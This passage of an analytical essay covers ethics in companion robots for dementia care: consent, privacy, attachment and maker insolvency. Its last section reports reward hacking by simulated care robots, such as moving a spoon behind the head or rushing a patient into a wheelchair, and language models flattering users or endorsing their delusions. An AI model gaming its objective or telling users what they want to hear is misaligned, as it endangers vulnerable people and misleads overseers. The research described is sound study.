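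Including him seems humane, and his behaviour is decent evidence that he wanted to touch the robot. But LOVOT also uses cameras and microphones to recognise and follow people, and his leaning forward doesn't show whether he accepted this. The paper's ethics statement reports that guardians or next of kin gave written consent for participants, but the paper doesn't explain how this fits a man who had neither. Largent and colleagues would have required a representative for him.

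Ames, To and colleagues (2026), in *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, offered a doll with a beating heart, virtual reality or a game of projected lights to patients on a 12-bed dementia ward in an Australian hospital. The team considered written consent too burdensome and asked only for verbal assent, which an assistant judged partly from patients' faces and body language. Patients accepted on 182 of 195 occasions.

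That suggests most of them welcomed the activity, although the assistant who interpreted their responses had been hired to use the devices and demonstrate their benefits. The team also recorded sessions without identifying patients, so the 13 refusals could have come from 13 people or from one man who refused every time, and a ward would need to know which in order to respect them.

The Swedish study *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* used a stricter standard. Researchers asked for assent close to each video recording of a person being helped to move, and left out anyone whose response was uncertain or who seemed displeased.

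The main objection to inferring consent or refusal from behaviour is that people misread it, for example by mistaking a protest for a symptom. In *Using a Robot to Address the Well-Being, Social Isolation, and Loneliness*, Austbø, Testad and Gjestsen (2025) report that one Norwegian care home resident became agitated after a video call with family through a robot. The resident may have disliked the robot or the call, or may have been upset that the family had gone. Largent and colleagues allow researchers to try to relieve the distress before treating it as a refusal, but not to cajole the person. It would be reasonable to take a companion robot away at the first sign of distress and offer it again another day.

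### Relatives and advance wishes

When someone can't decide, a relative often decides for them. Ideally, the relative chooses what the person would have chosen, and falls back on the person's best interests only if there is no way to tell. Largent and colleagues note that studies have repeatedly found mismatches between what people say they want and what their relatives think they want. Dewing writes that people with dementia often object to a carer consenting for them.

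Hung and colleagues describe a woman who was delighted to join a group session with PARO, although her son found it embarrassing and childish. He changed his mind after talking to his siblings. If he had been the only person signing consent forms, she might have missed something she enjoyed.

Relatives who decide about monitoring have their own interest in it, because a camera lets them worry less. They can still be good judges, and many people would rather trust a daughter than a stranger. Largent and colleagues cite a survey in which most older Americans would give their representative some or complete leeway. But a relative who wants a camera should have to explain how it will help the person being monitored.

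In principle, advance wishes avoid the guesswork. The Act requires carers to consider any relevant written statement that the person made while they had capacity, and researchers may not act against such a statement if they know of it and the person hasn't withdrawn it. However, few people have written instructions about research, and in the United States such instructions aren't legally binding. Older instructions may also not cover newer devices, since someone writing in 2015 is unlikely to have anticipated a doll that runs on a language model.

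Dewing's deeper objection is that following past wishes can mean ignoring the person as they are now. A retired judge might have written that nobody was ever to give her a doll, yet now hug one all afternoon. Taking it away to honour the statement would be cruel. If she also wrote that she didn't want anyone recording her, that wish should count for more. Her enjoyment is good evidence that she wants the doll now, but it doesn't show how she feels about being recorded, so her earlier view on that may be the only one available.

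### The case for supported decisions

Disability-rights advocates object altogether to substituted decision-making, in which one person decides for another. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges governments to provide the support they need to exercise it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the treaty called for supported decision-making to replace substituted decision-making. On this view, a failed capacity test mostly shows that the person needed better support.

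Paul (2024) argues for supported decision-making in dementia research because it would remove barriers to taking part and promote autonomy. A trusted person might take notes or help weigh the pros and cons, but the person with dementia makes the choice. There is some evidence that support works. Largent and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a memory and organisational aid improved the ability of people with mild dementia to consent to an early-stage Alzheimer's drug trial. They also recommend avoiding late afternoons and evenings, when symptoms can worsen.

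For the woman with the doll, support could mean playing back one of her own recordings, showing her a photograph of the welfare worker, and asking, "Is it all right if she hears this?" With that help, she might pass a test she failed when someone read her a privacy policy.

A helper who supports someone in making a decision can also steer it, and this becomes easier as the person's impairment becomes more severe. Someone with severe dementia may have no view about data sharing for the helper to draw out. Somebody else then makes the decision, and calling it supported only makes it harder to challenge. Support should probably be the normal approach in mild dementia and for many decisions in moderate dementia, and where it fails, someone else should openly decide on the person's behalf. Even then, the person should take part as far as they can. *A Tale of Two Capacities* links assent and dissent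 to an adult's right to support in deciding, and describes research guidelines that call for both even when a representative has consented.

### Who gets left out

Studies often deal with difficult consent by excluding the people who can't give it. Austbø and colleagues meant to be as inclusive as possible but excluded residents with severe dementia and anyone for whom they couldn't obtain consent or the advice of a consultee, usually a relative. Five residents used the robot. The Japanese BOCCO emo trial excluded everyone with cognitive impairment. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed 39 home studies, 13 of which included people with cognitive impairment.

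Excluding people who can't consent protects them from research they don't understand, but it also skews the evidence. People who can sign a consent form can usually also complain or turn the robot off, so a trial limited to them would tend to underestimate how often a robot distresses someone who can do neither. Largent and colleagues consider it justified to enrol people without capacity when the research concerns their own condition and wouldn't work with a less vulnerable group. PARO trials in severe dementia seem to qualify.

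Exclusion also affects who gets a robot. Public schemes differ, and the Gwangju scheme gave its dolls specifically to people with mild cognitive impairment. A programme that followed the advice of ElliQ's maker would exclude people with severe impairment, which may well be right for a talking robot whose speech they can't follow. A rule that every user must provide a signature or have a relative is harder to defend, because it excludes people like Mr Lee, who have the least company.

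Residents are sometimes left out even when no rule excludes them. In one Canadian care home, staff invited only English speakers to sessions with PARO, a robotic seal that doesn't speak. Hung and colleagues describe Mrs Zhang, an 85-year-old Mandarin speaker who sat nearby, watching and smiling. When a researcher invited her over, she hugged the robot and told it about her white cat.

### Where the recordings go

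Several parties can receive what a user says to a Hyodol doll. Users agree to share health recordings with welfare workers, and the company also uses voice recordings internally to train the doll's chatbot, according to AFP's *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for elderly*. Because the doll converses through ChatGPT, at least the text of what the user says presumably reaches OpenAI as well.

A user might reasonably accept one of these uses and refuse another. Sending a complaint of chest pain to a nurse could save the user's life, while training the chatbot mainly helps the company and its future customers. If someone fails the capacity test for data sharing, their best interests could still justify alerting a nurse, but it is hard to see how they would justify training the chatbot.

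The owner's consent doesn't cover visitors, such as a neighbour who talks about her divorce near the microphone. Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, didn't tell AFP what happens to such speech. It would help if the doll showed a light while recording and had a button that visitors could press to stop it. In a care home, a moving camera could film people who have nothing to do with the robot's user. Relatives could have steered the Norwegian video-call robot from their phones, but the team didn't use this feature, and the dementia unit switched to a tabletop stand.

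Some people refuse recording when they are able to. In the German therapy-robot project, several members of the focus group would take part only if nobody recorded audio or video, so the team took written notes. Before the group watched clips of the robot with residents, Wasic and colleagues blacked out the faces and removed all sound except the robot's voice. Other projects could easily copy this.

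Kim told AFP that Hyodol has strict data security protocols, but an independent security test would be much better evidence than the company's own description. A thief or fraudster could learn from such recordings that someone lives alone, is confused in the evenings and misses her son. Storing thousands of users' recordings together would let one breach expose them all. Each extra connection also gives attackers another way in. Six of the robots reviewed by Karaosmanoglu and colleagues belonged to larger systems with sensors around the home and apps for users and carers, and a shared password on a carer's phone could give access to the whole system. The simplest protection is to delete recordings once they have served their purpose.

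Seven of the 39 home studies reported privacy concerns as a barrier to using the robot. People in the other 32 may also have had concerns. Karaosmanoglu and colleagues found that researchers in the field give limited attention to ethical and legal matters, so some may not have asked about privacy.

### What monitoring gives back

Monitoring can also give people more freedom. The cameras and sensors around Brian Marquis's flat are part of a system that lets his wife go out and may help him keep living at home. Care homes also watch their residents, and someone who opens a bedroom door every two hours invades the resident's privacy and may wake her. A camera would be less intrusive for some people.

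The Act requires a carer, before acting for someone who lacks capacity, to consider whether something less restrictive of the person's rights and freedom would achieve the purpose as effectively. If the purpose is to know when a woman gets out of bed, a bed sensor can do that without filming her undressing. If staff need to see whether she has fallen, the camera could stay off until the sensor raises an alarm. Continuous video would need a much stronger reason, and a relative's wish to look in at any time probably wouldn't be enough.

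Consent is also less free when refusing has serious consequences. A man whose family tells him he must accept the camera or move into a care home may say yes while hating it. His choice can still be valid if those are the only options, but often they aren't, and a pendant alarm or an evening visit might be enough. If he accepts the camera, his family should agree on a date to decide whether to keep it. They could then ask whether it has let him do anything he otherwise couldn't, such as sleep in his own bed or spend an afternoon alone.

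## Attachment, dependence and the loss of the robot

If a family agrees on a date to decide whether a robot stays, the person may not want to give it up by then. Jin Deok-soon, a South Korean widow, got a Hyodol doll through a three-month trial at a welfare centre, according to Inquirer's *Can AI robots replace family?* (2026). When the trial ended, she couldn't bear to return it because she "got attached".

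People often use "dependence" to mean emotional attachment to a robot. They also use it when a person loses a skill because a robot has taken over the task, or when a whole care arrangement relies on one device. These problems don't always occur together. A man might feel no attachment to the robot that reminds him to take his pills and still be unable to manage without it.

### Emotional attachment

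Attachment usually grows as the robot becomes familiar. In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, some people were confused or uncomfortable when a robot first arrived in their home. They got used to it and were still talking to it at the end of the trial, though less than in the first week.

Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone, says she prefers her Hyodol doll to people. She had been through a difficult divorce, and after major back surgery she became severely depressed and spent hours staring at the ceiling. She told AFP, in an interview published by The Star, that at her age "there is nothing harder than being hurt by people", and that the doll never hurts her. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended the doll to her, worries that such dolls could lead families to visit less.

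Loving a doll becomes harmful if losing it causes more distress than having it gave comfort, or if the person gives up something they would otherwise have valued. Bang doesn't seem to have given up much, since her daughter lives far away and has health problems of her own. A companion that never disagrees with her could make other people seem even less appealing, but her account doesn't show whether this has happened.

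Attachment is riskier when a person can't understand why the robot has gone. In a Swedish study, Wang and colleagues describe a resident with dementia who screamed and searched for a robotic dog when someone took it away to clean it and change its battery. A care worker could explain that the dog would be back in ten minutes, but the resident might forget this before it returned. In the same study, three women "adopted" a robotic cat on the same day, believing it was their own. Bradwell, in *Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, mentions earlier reports of jealousy and over-attachment with these pets.

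Nobody knows how common such strong attachment is. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* reports that some people with dementia formed a strong bond with their robotic pet, but doesn't give a rate. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* measured attachment several times in 17 residents of retirement villages, but it studied typical ageing rather than dementia.

### Skills lost through disuse

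If a robot fetches every drink, its user walks less and their legs get weaker. Reminders could weaken habits in the same way. A woman who used to leave her tablets beside the kettle may stop once a robot announces each dose. If the robot then breaks, she no longer has the old habit to rely on, and dementia makes it hard to relearn.

Relying on a robot's reminders harms a person with dementia only if she loses an ability she would otherwise have kept. Dementia takes away the same abilities, so comparing her before and after she got the robot wouldn't show which caused the loss. A better test would randomly assign people to a reminding robot or an ordinary pillbox for a year, then give everyone the pillbox for one supervised week. If the robot group missed more doses that week, the robot probably weakened their ability to manage their medication. None of the companion robot trials described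 so far included such a test, so loss of skills is a plausible risk that they haven't measured.

Some users become more active. Kim Choong-ki, a man in his sixties who had been homeless at times, told the Korea Herald that his Hyodol doll's repeated reminders annoyed him at first. Two years later, he was getting up earlier, going for walks and exercising again. The doll prompts him to move, whereas a robot that fetches things removes a reason to get up. A robot that can both prompt and fetch should therefore let people do the parts of a task they can still manage.

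With memory, there may be a trade-off. Someone with a progressive disease might reasonably accept losing the habit of remembering her heart pills a few months sooner if she misses fewer of them in the meantime.

### Reliance on a single device

When a New York widow called Elicati fell in her TV room, her ElliQ detected her calling out and phoned her neighbour, then her daughter in another state, according to Fortune (2023). She was shaken but unhurt. This is a good reason to have the device, but if her family had then cancelled a pendant alarm or asked the neighbour to stop looking in, a fault in the ElliQ during a later fall could have left her on the floor with no way to call for help.

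A robot that works 99% of the time is out of action for about three and a half days a year. If its user also had an alarm that worked 99% of the time, and the two failed independently, both would be down at once for only about 53 minutes a year (0.01 × 0.01 × 8,760 hours). But two devices on the same broadband connection don't fail independently. A pendant alarm with its own mobile connection would be a better backup than a second device on the home Wi-Fi, and a neighbour who knocks every morning might be better still.

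Reliance on a robot's reminders is easy to miss because it causes no trouble while the robot works. Unlike following a robot's wrong advice, it becomes dangerous when the robot does nothing. Ahn So-hyun, 72, is blind in one eye and can barely see with the other. Her Chorong doll reminds her to check the gas and electricity and to take her keys. Her welfare centre could find out how much she relies on the doll by switching it off for a day while someone stays with her.

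### Do robots replace human contact?

Robots give people something to talk about. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a resident said that Furby, a furry talking toy, was laughing because she was tickling its belly. Another replied, "Oh, I thought he was laughing at your face!" In a Danish study, a care worker asked a woman who was stroking the robot Sanne whether it looked nice. She said it was really cute and could easily be "a regular one", except that it couldn't talk.

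There is much less measured evidence that people talked more. Sixteen of the 26 studies reported that people communicated more with others or took part in more activities, but only one improvement in communication was statistically significant, among three women who used the avatar robot Telenoid. Of the 22 studies that specified whether a facilitator was present, 20 had one, so the facilitator may account for some of the extra conversation.

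Bradwell's trial of robotic pets in eight care homes in Cornwall, England, found the largest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms in Kim and Jeon's review, but no significant difference in residents' communication difficulties. Researchers took the final measurements in May 2020, during the COVID-19 lockdown of care homes, so the trial can't show how the pets would affect ordinary family visits.

Bradwell also describes an American hospital trial by Wexler and colleagues that compared a robotic pet with human company. Eighty older patients kept a pet throughout their stay, while 80 others had 15-minute visits from a nursing student. The patients with pets were less lonely and had less delirium and fewer falls. A pet that is there all night may well do more for a lonely patient than a short visit from a stranger, but the trial doesn't show that it could replace family. It is also unclear whether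 any of the patients had dementia.

The evidence that robots replace people comes mostly from interviews. Yoon Jae-duk, who has lived alone for 45 years and has a talking robot called Dasom, says his conversations at senior centres rarely last long, "so I want to come home quickly and talk with Dasom". He might have left early even without a robot at home. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, some only children who lived far from their parents were willing to let a robot make up for part of their absence, though one said it wouldn't "replace the human part". Sons and daughters who think this way could start to visit less, but the interviews don't show that any did.

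*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes what may be the best evidence against replacement, a two-month controlled study in which robots reduced the social isolation of people living alone. None of these results includes a count of how often relatives visited or phoned, which is needed to test Oh's worry.

Robots could also replace human care through public budgets, without any family choosing it. A South Korean presidential committee has warned that the country could be short of 990,000 care workers by 2043, and the health ministry is planning a "smart home for seniors" scheme that would include companion robots. A district that hands out robot dolls might then send its welfare workers round less often. Counting visits before and after the dolls arrive would show whether this was happening.

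Data covering several years are missing. The longest study in the review by Wang and colleagues lasted nine months. *A Longitudinal Study of Older Adults’ Acceptance of Robot Companions* (Rebola and Malle, 2021) followed 19 people with robotic pets for six months, but they had little loneliness or depression at the start, and neither fell further. In a newer and larger company study of about 1,230 Hyodol users, which the Korea Herald covered in March 2026, the share at high risk of depression fell by 35.7% and the share at high risk from loneliness by 24.7%. These are before-and-after figures, and the article mentions no comparison group. The 2025 Hyodol study didn't have one either. So the recent data can't show whether several years with a robot leave people with fewer skills or fewer visitors.

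### Breakdowns, ended trials and unpaid subscriptions

Kim Choong-ki's Hyodol once broke down and was away for a month for repairs. "I felt so empty," he said. "I just waited for it to come back." He knew why the doll was gone and that it would return, but a person with moderate dementia might not understand this.

Trials have a planned end, and participants react very differently when the robot is removed. In the Canadian part of *Living with a robot at home*, residents had used a robot for virtual visits. After its removal, one said, "I have a friend and he left. I liked seeing people through him." Another had also enjoyed the visits but expected no change in his life, because he could easily call his family on the phone beside his bed. If researchers take their last measurements before they collect the robot, their results will include the comfort it gave but not the loss some participants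 feel afterward.

Users can lose a robot when they can no longer afford the subscription. ElliQ costs at least $40 a month plus a $250 initiation fee, according to Fortune (2026), or at least $730 in the first year. Public programmes spare many users this cost, but those users can lose the robot if they lose their eligibility. Washington State, for example, covers ElliQ for people enrolled in certain Medicaid long-term care programmes, as Fierce Healthcare reports. The state should decide in advance what happens to the robot if someone no longer qualifies.

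### What happened when Aldebaran failed

Aldebaran, the French company that developed NAO and Pepper, had sold about 20,000 NAOs and 17,000 Peppers, according to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025). Pepper's owners had trouble maintaining their robots years before the company became insolvent. HRI Podcast's *Aldebaran Again* (2022) describes how software updates stopped, replacement batteries sold out, and a market in unofficial repairs and spare parts emerged.

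Aldebaran filed for insolvency in February 2025, after running up debts of 150 million euros since 2019, and closed permanently on 2 June. Its closing notice, *Contact us*, referred Pepper owners to SoftBank Robotics and gave NAO owners software to download and install themselves. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported that RobotLAB, which services thousands of Aldebaran robots, tried to reassure customers that a well-funded buyer was on the way.

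Maxvision, a Chinese security technology company, bought Aldebaran's core assets in July and promised to maintain customer support. In late August it set up a French company, Maxtronics, to continue NAO's development, sales and support. By then, NAO owners had waited nearly three months since the closure.

Pepper's ownership was less clear. Aldebaran's notice named SoftBank as the owner, while The Robot Report described Maxvision's purchase as including rights to both NAO and Pepper. Maxtronics mentions only NAO when describing its purpose. A care home with a broken Pepper could reasonably have been unsure which company to call.

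Pepper does not work without access to its maker's AI cloud, according to heise online's *Aldebaran insolvency process*. NAO owners could at least keep a copy of the robot's software, although a care home may have nobody who knows how to install it.

None of these accounts describes a care home whose robot stopped working or a resident who missed one. The worried owners in heise online's article were universities. Aldebaran's failure is therefore good evidence that support for a widely used robot can become uncertain, but it doesn't show how this affects people with dementia.

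A robot that relies completely on its maker's servers can stop working soon after the maker fails. Moxie, a robot for children with social and emotional needs, was due to become "a heavy, lifeless doll" within days of its maker's collapse, according to heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt*. A Joy for All cat, by contrast, should keep purring without its maker as long as someone changes the batteries.

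More closures are likely. Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years* counts at least 29 Chinese robotics companies that have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since 2025, though it doesn't single out care robots. In early December 2026, Enchanted Tools, a French company started by an Aldebaran co-founder, announced that it was entering liquidation and looking for a buyer. It had launched a new version of its Mirokaï service robot less than six months earlier, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Enchanted Tools, fabricant du robot Mirokaï, entre en liquidation judiciaire* (2026).

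### Planning the withdrawal and paying for support

The chance of losing a robot is a weak reason not to provide one. Favourite care workers leave and real cats die, yet few people would deny someone a care worker or a cat for that reason. But the loss of a robot is often predictable, so the people who provide it can plan for the loss before the robot arrives.

A withdrawal plan should state what will replace each of the robot's functions and who decides when to remove it. For the resident who screamed, staff could keep a second, identical Joy for All dog, which is cheap, to hand her while they clean the first. The Canadian resident who missed seeing people could have practised video calls on a tablet before losing the robot. Replacing a talking doll is harder because a loan doll won't have a record of what the owner told the old one unless the company transfers the data, and the owner may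 not want that.

Leaving the robot with its users is often the simplest plan. Bradwell's team gave its robot pets to the care homes to keep, and residents went on using them over the eight months of the study. People can still value a robot after its maker has retired it. *The robot that stayed* studied 19 families with such a robot, and 12 of them described strong affection for it or treated it like a person. The families had children, so older people might react differently, particularly if the robot had stopped talking.

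Whoever introduces the robot should pay for a reasonable period of continued support; in a trial, that is the funder. Another year of ElliQ for 54 people, the number in Baycrest's trial, would cost about $26,000 at the basic price. Public programmes should budget for repairs and loan devices as well as the first delivery.

An insolvent maker usually cannot provide the support it promised. When the operator of the Australian business Robot My Life went into liquidation, customers could no longer get repairs or refunds and could only lodge a claim with the liquidator, according to NT Consumer Affairs' *Robot My Life operator in liquidation*. Large buyers such as Medicaid could require makers to set aside money with a third party, along with software that lets the robot run without the company's servers. This would raise prices and might put off small companies, so it makes most sense for robots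 that people rely on for medicines or emergency calls.

Support doesn't have to last for ever. If a woman's dementia progresses until she no longer notices the doll, the money would be better spent on someone to sit with her.

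## Specification gaming in care tasks

Whoever pays for a care robot wants to know whether it helps, and usually measures something easy to count, such as answered reminders or minutes of conversation. Specification gaming occurs when a system raises the count without helping.

A robot's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. Each policy has a proxy score, P(π), which somebody can count, and a welfare score, W(π), which reflects how well the person does. A system that maximises the proxy picks the policy with the highest P, and the person loses the difference between the highest W available and the W of that policy. If the same policy has the highest score on both measures, the loss is zero, so an imperfect proxy can be harmless. The risk grows as the system tries more policies, because a wider search is more likely to find one that scores well on the proxy without helping the person.

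Software trained by reinforcement learning can find such a policy without anyone intending it, because it tries behaviours its developers never imagined. A robot with fixed rules can't do this, so if it nags, its maker chose nagging or a buyer asked for a high response rate. A maker can also drift into the same mistake by testing two versions of the software and releasing whichever gets more responses. People can correct their own mistake by replacing the poor target, but a learning system may find a loophole in the new target too.

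### A robot that asks whether the pill is gone

Suppose a company scores a robot on how many doses the user says she has taken. The robot could remind her once for each dose, or repeat the reminder until she says she has taken it. The figures below are invented. Welfare is one point for each correct dose, minus five for each double dose.

| Per 100 scheduled doses | Remind once | Repeat until she says yes |
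|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements (the proxy) | 70 | 95 |
| Correct doses | 66 | 68 |
| Double doses | 0 | 4 |
| Missed doses | 34 | 28 |
| Welfare | 66 | 48 |

Repeating the reminder scores higher on the proxy, 95 to 70, but reminding her once is better for her, 66 to 48. This result doesn't depend on the exact penalty for a double dose. Repeating adds two correct doses and four double doses, so it is worse whenever a double dose does more than half as much harm as a correct dose does good. That is almost certainly true of a blood thinner, though it might not be true of a vitamin.

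Repeating the reminder also makes acknowledgement a less informative proxy. At least 4 of the 70 acknowledgements don't correspond to a correct dose with one reminder, compared with at least 27 of the 95 with repeated reminders.

If the woman had a good memory, she could say at the second reminder that she had already taken the tablet, and she would usually be right. With memory loss, she may take it after the first reminder, forget, and take another after the third. She may also say yes out of politeness or to stop the voice. The robot is there because her memory is unreliable, but her recollection is its only evidence of whether she took the tablet.

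Zubatiy and colleagues report that users in the American medication trial told the smart speaker about their pill organisers and schedule changes, but it couldn't use this information. A robot that needed a yes would ask again after such a reply.

### Quiet residents, long conversations and silent alarms

A care home might score a robot on how quiet the residents are, because quietness is easy to measure and often means that people are calm. But a resident also goes quiet when she gives up asking for help. The agitation questionnaire in the Australian PARO trial has a similar weakness, although the researchers also checked video for signs of pleasure, which a withdrawn resident wouldn't show.

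*Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot trained to coach a simulated person with dementia through shopping. At each step, the robot lost five points if the person was angry and one point each for forgetfulness, confusion and disengagement. It gained 50 points when the person finished part of the task. The software counted that part as finished once the person had started it and showed none of the four states, without separately checking whether they had picked the right item.

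That shortcut is harmless in a simulation that assumes anyone without these symptoms will complete the task, but a real shopper could be cheerful and attentive while holding the wrong tin. In one simulated exchange, the person angrily said they had already done it, and the robot replied that the person was doing great.

Yuan and colleagues penalise disengagement, which includes falling quiet, so their robot can't earn full reward when the person is silent. But they penalise anger more heavily, so a policy that turned an angry person into a withdrawn one would lose four fewer points at every step. The learned policy instead answered anger with encouragement, the only help that reduced anger in the simulation.

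Minutes of use are a similarly poor measure of companionship. Some of the heaviest users in the smart speaker trials were repeating failed requests, so a company could increase minutes of use by making the robot worse at understanding people. The measure would still be poor if speech recognition improved. Zubatiy and colleagues are now testing Robin, a voice assistant with a language model that checks in with older people twice a day. If someone hears the weather and a reminder and has no need to reply, they have benefited, but the system records no user interaction, just as it would if they had been out of the room. The researchers now recommend giving more weight to what users say in interviews than to usage counts. Interviews can mislead too, as with ElliQ's 95% loneliness figure, but they can reveal why someone talked to the device for an hour.

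Counting alarms as a measure of safety can be more dangerous. In the earlier fall-detection example of an invented 50-resident home, the detector with the fewest false alarms also missed the most falls. A manager who paid the supplier for fewer alarms would get that detector. Counting falls instead would avoid this problem, but staff can reduce falls by keeping people in their chairs, where their legs get weaker.

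### Feeding, bathing and lifting in simulation

The clearest evidence of reward errors in care tasks comes from simulated robots. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulator that many later projects build on or resemble. Its six tasks are scratching an itch, bathing, feeding, giving a drink, dressing and moving an arm. In the feeding task, the robot earns reward for bringing a spoon closer to the mouth and getting food in. A second part of the reward represents the person's preferences by subtracting points for things like fast movements, spills and excessive force.

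The researchers had to choose a weight for each of these. They gave spilling a weight of 1 and force applied away from the target a weight of 0.01. A robot's gentleness therefore depends on a weight that someone chose, and a person with fragile skin might want a different one. The two costs have different units, so the weights don't mean that a spill is a hundred times worse than a shove.

The bathing task also defines success narrowly. The simulated robot wipes markers off a person's right arm, and a trial counts as a success once 30% of the markers are gone. This is a sensible way to begin research, but it falls far short of bathing someone.

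The rewards in *Assistive Gym* leave out much of what people value in care, including the user's agency, which *GRACE* (2025) examines. In its simulated bed bath, the robot either asks the user to move an arm or moves it for them, and the paper reports a trade-off between success and agency. A robot rewarded only for clean arms might always move the user's arm itself, and the user would lose practice at moving it. *Learning to Assist* (2026) rewards a simulated carer partly for the height of the other person's head, which is a good sign that the person is getting up but doesn't show whether they wanted to.

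Some developers have software infer the reward from people's preferences between pairs of attempts instead of writing it by hand, but this can fail too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a reward trained on more than 52,000 comparisons of simulated robots. In the feeding task, the learned reward scored the better of two unseen attempts higher 97.6% of the time. Yet a robot trained to maximise that reward fed the person successfully in only 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

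In nearly all the examples, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so the learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth when it should have used the absolute distance. On a signed scale, a spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth is at +20 and the mouth is at 0. If smaller numbers are always better, then −10, which is behind the person's head, scores better than 0. The learned reward gave 277 for moving the spoon behind the head and 124 for proper feeding, while the true reward gave −27 and 129.

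Scratching an itch had even worse results, with 1% success compared with 97%, because the robot earned its reward by turning part of its arm in circles. The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, so confused or tired human judges didn't cause the failure. High accuracy on past examples didn't show what would happen once a robot started searching for the highest score.

The most recent cases come from the lifting robot AIREC and include more than the simulated patients that it threw or carried by the ankles. Miller and colleagues at first rewarded the software at every time step for how precisely it had placed the person in the wheelchair. The software learned to rush there so that it could collect the reward for longer, and it placed the person less precisely.

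Suppose a trial lasts 100 steps. A robot that arrives at step 20 with a placement worth 0.6 per step collects 48 points over the remaining 80 steps, while one that arrives at step 60 with a placement worth 0.9 collects only 36. The team solved this by rewarding each *change* in precision. If uₜ is the precision at step t, the changes add up to the final precision minus the starting precision, u_T − u₀, however long the robot takes. If both robots start from zero, the slower, more precise one now earns 0.9 and the faster one earns 0.6.

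The team also had to stop the software from earning points for returning the robot's arms to rest while pushing the person aside, so it awarded those points only while the person stayed in place. Both fixes seem sound, but they address loopholes that the researchers could see in simulation, where the robot wasn't holding a real person.

### Why approval training produces agreement

Language models bring a related problem, sycophancy, into robots that people already own. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers commonly train language models using people's approval as a proxy for a good answer. They ask people to choose between pairs of replies, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

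In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In their idealised version of the training, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly the training favours high-reward replies.

In a hypothetical example, a model agrees with a certain false belief 40% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Training at β = 1 raises agreement to 0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6), or about 64%, and training at β = 2 raises it to 83%. If correction scored one point higher instead, agreement would fall to about 20% at β = 1. Training therefore amplifies whichever reply the raters tended to favour.

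Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on prompts containing a false belief. For roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, replies that agreed with the belief scored higher on average. Selecting replies more aggressively by reward made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So training for approval produces flattery on a large minority of such questions, but not on all of them.

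They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, because raters like answers that match their own beliefs. This would apply to a companion robot that learned from its owner's reactions. A woman who believes that her neighbour steals her purse would presumably prefer a reply that agrees with her, and might not remember that the purse once turned up in a drawer.

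### Replies to false and delusional beliefs

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

Newer models vary widely in how often they support a user's delusions. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 16-turn conversations with simulated users who became increasingly distressed. In one version the user also held a delusion, such as that self-harm served a spiritual purpose. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 supported the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The models recognised distress about equally often whether or not the user held a delusion, but they were up to 4.5 times less likely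 to direct a user with a delusion to help.

A small open model can run inside a robot and keep conversations private, but the small models in this test were the most likely to endorse a delusion. Warmth, which makers of companion robots are trying to sell, may add to the problem. Aquilina and colleagues cite research showing that training a model to be warm makes it validate more false beliefs.

None of the simulated users had dementia, and their delusions were about things like sentient AI and religious missions. In dementia care, carers may also agree with a false belief to avoid distress. Wang and colleagues give the example of a carer who goes along with a person's belief that the carer is their office assistant. A standard test would mark that as sycophancy. A robot trained never to agree with a false belief might tell a widow who thinks her husband is alive that he is dead, and do so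 every evening.

A more useful question is what the person will do next. The robot can usually ask about her work if she believes she is at the office, but if she wrongly believes she hasn't taken her blood thinner, agreeing could lead her to take a second dose.

Care staff can get sycophantic answers too. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four models about fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait. The answers mentioned fewer ethical concerns as the questions made it clearer that the user wanted the bus stop. GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0 out of seven points, and Mistral Large's fell from 6.0 to 0.2.

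The drop probably overstates the sycophancy. The neutral question asked for professional assessments, while the last question asked for help with installation, so the models listed fewer objections partly because the request was different. Each model also answered each question only five times, and one of the four models graded all the answers. Still, a ward manager who wants a second opinion would do better to ask the neutral question.

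### No known case in a deployed robot

No deployed care robot has been shown to game its objective. The feeding, scratching and lifting failures all occurred in simulation, and the sycophancy tests used only text conversations. Most home robots follow fixed rules or use an already trained language model, so they have little chance to learn a loophole from their owner. Sycophancy is the most likely exception, because a language model can already be sycophantic when it is installed.

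The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. If a robot collected acknowledgements from people who had not taken their tablets, its record would look excellent, and someone would have to count the tablets to discover the problem.

### Checks that the robot can't influence

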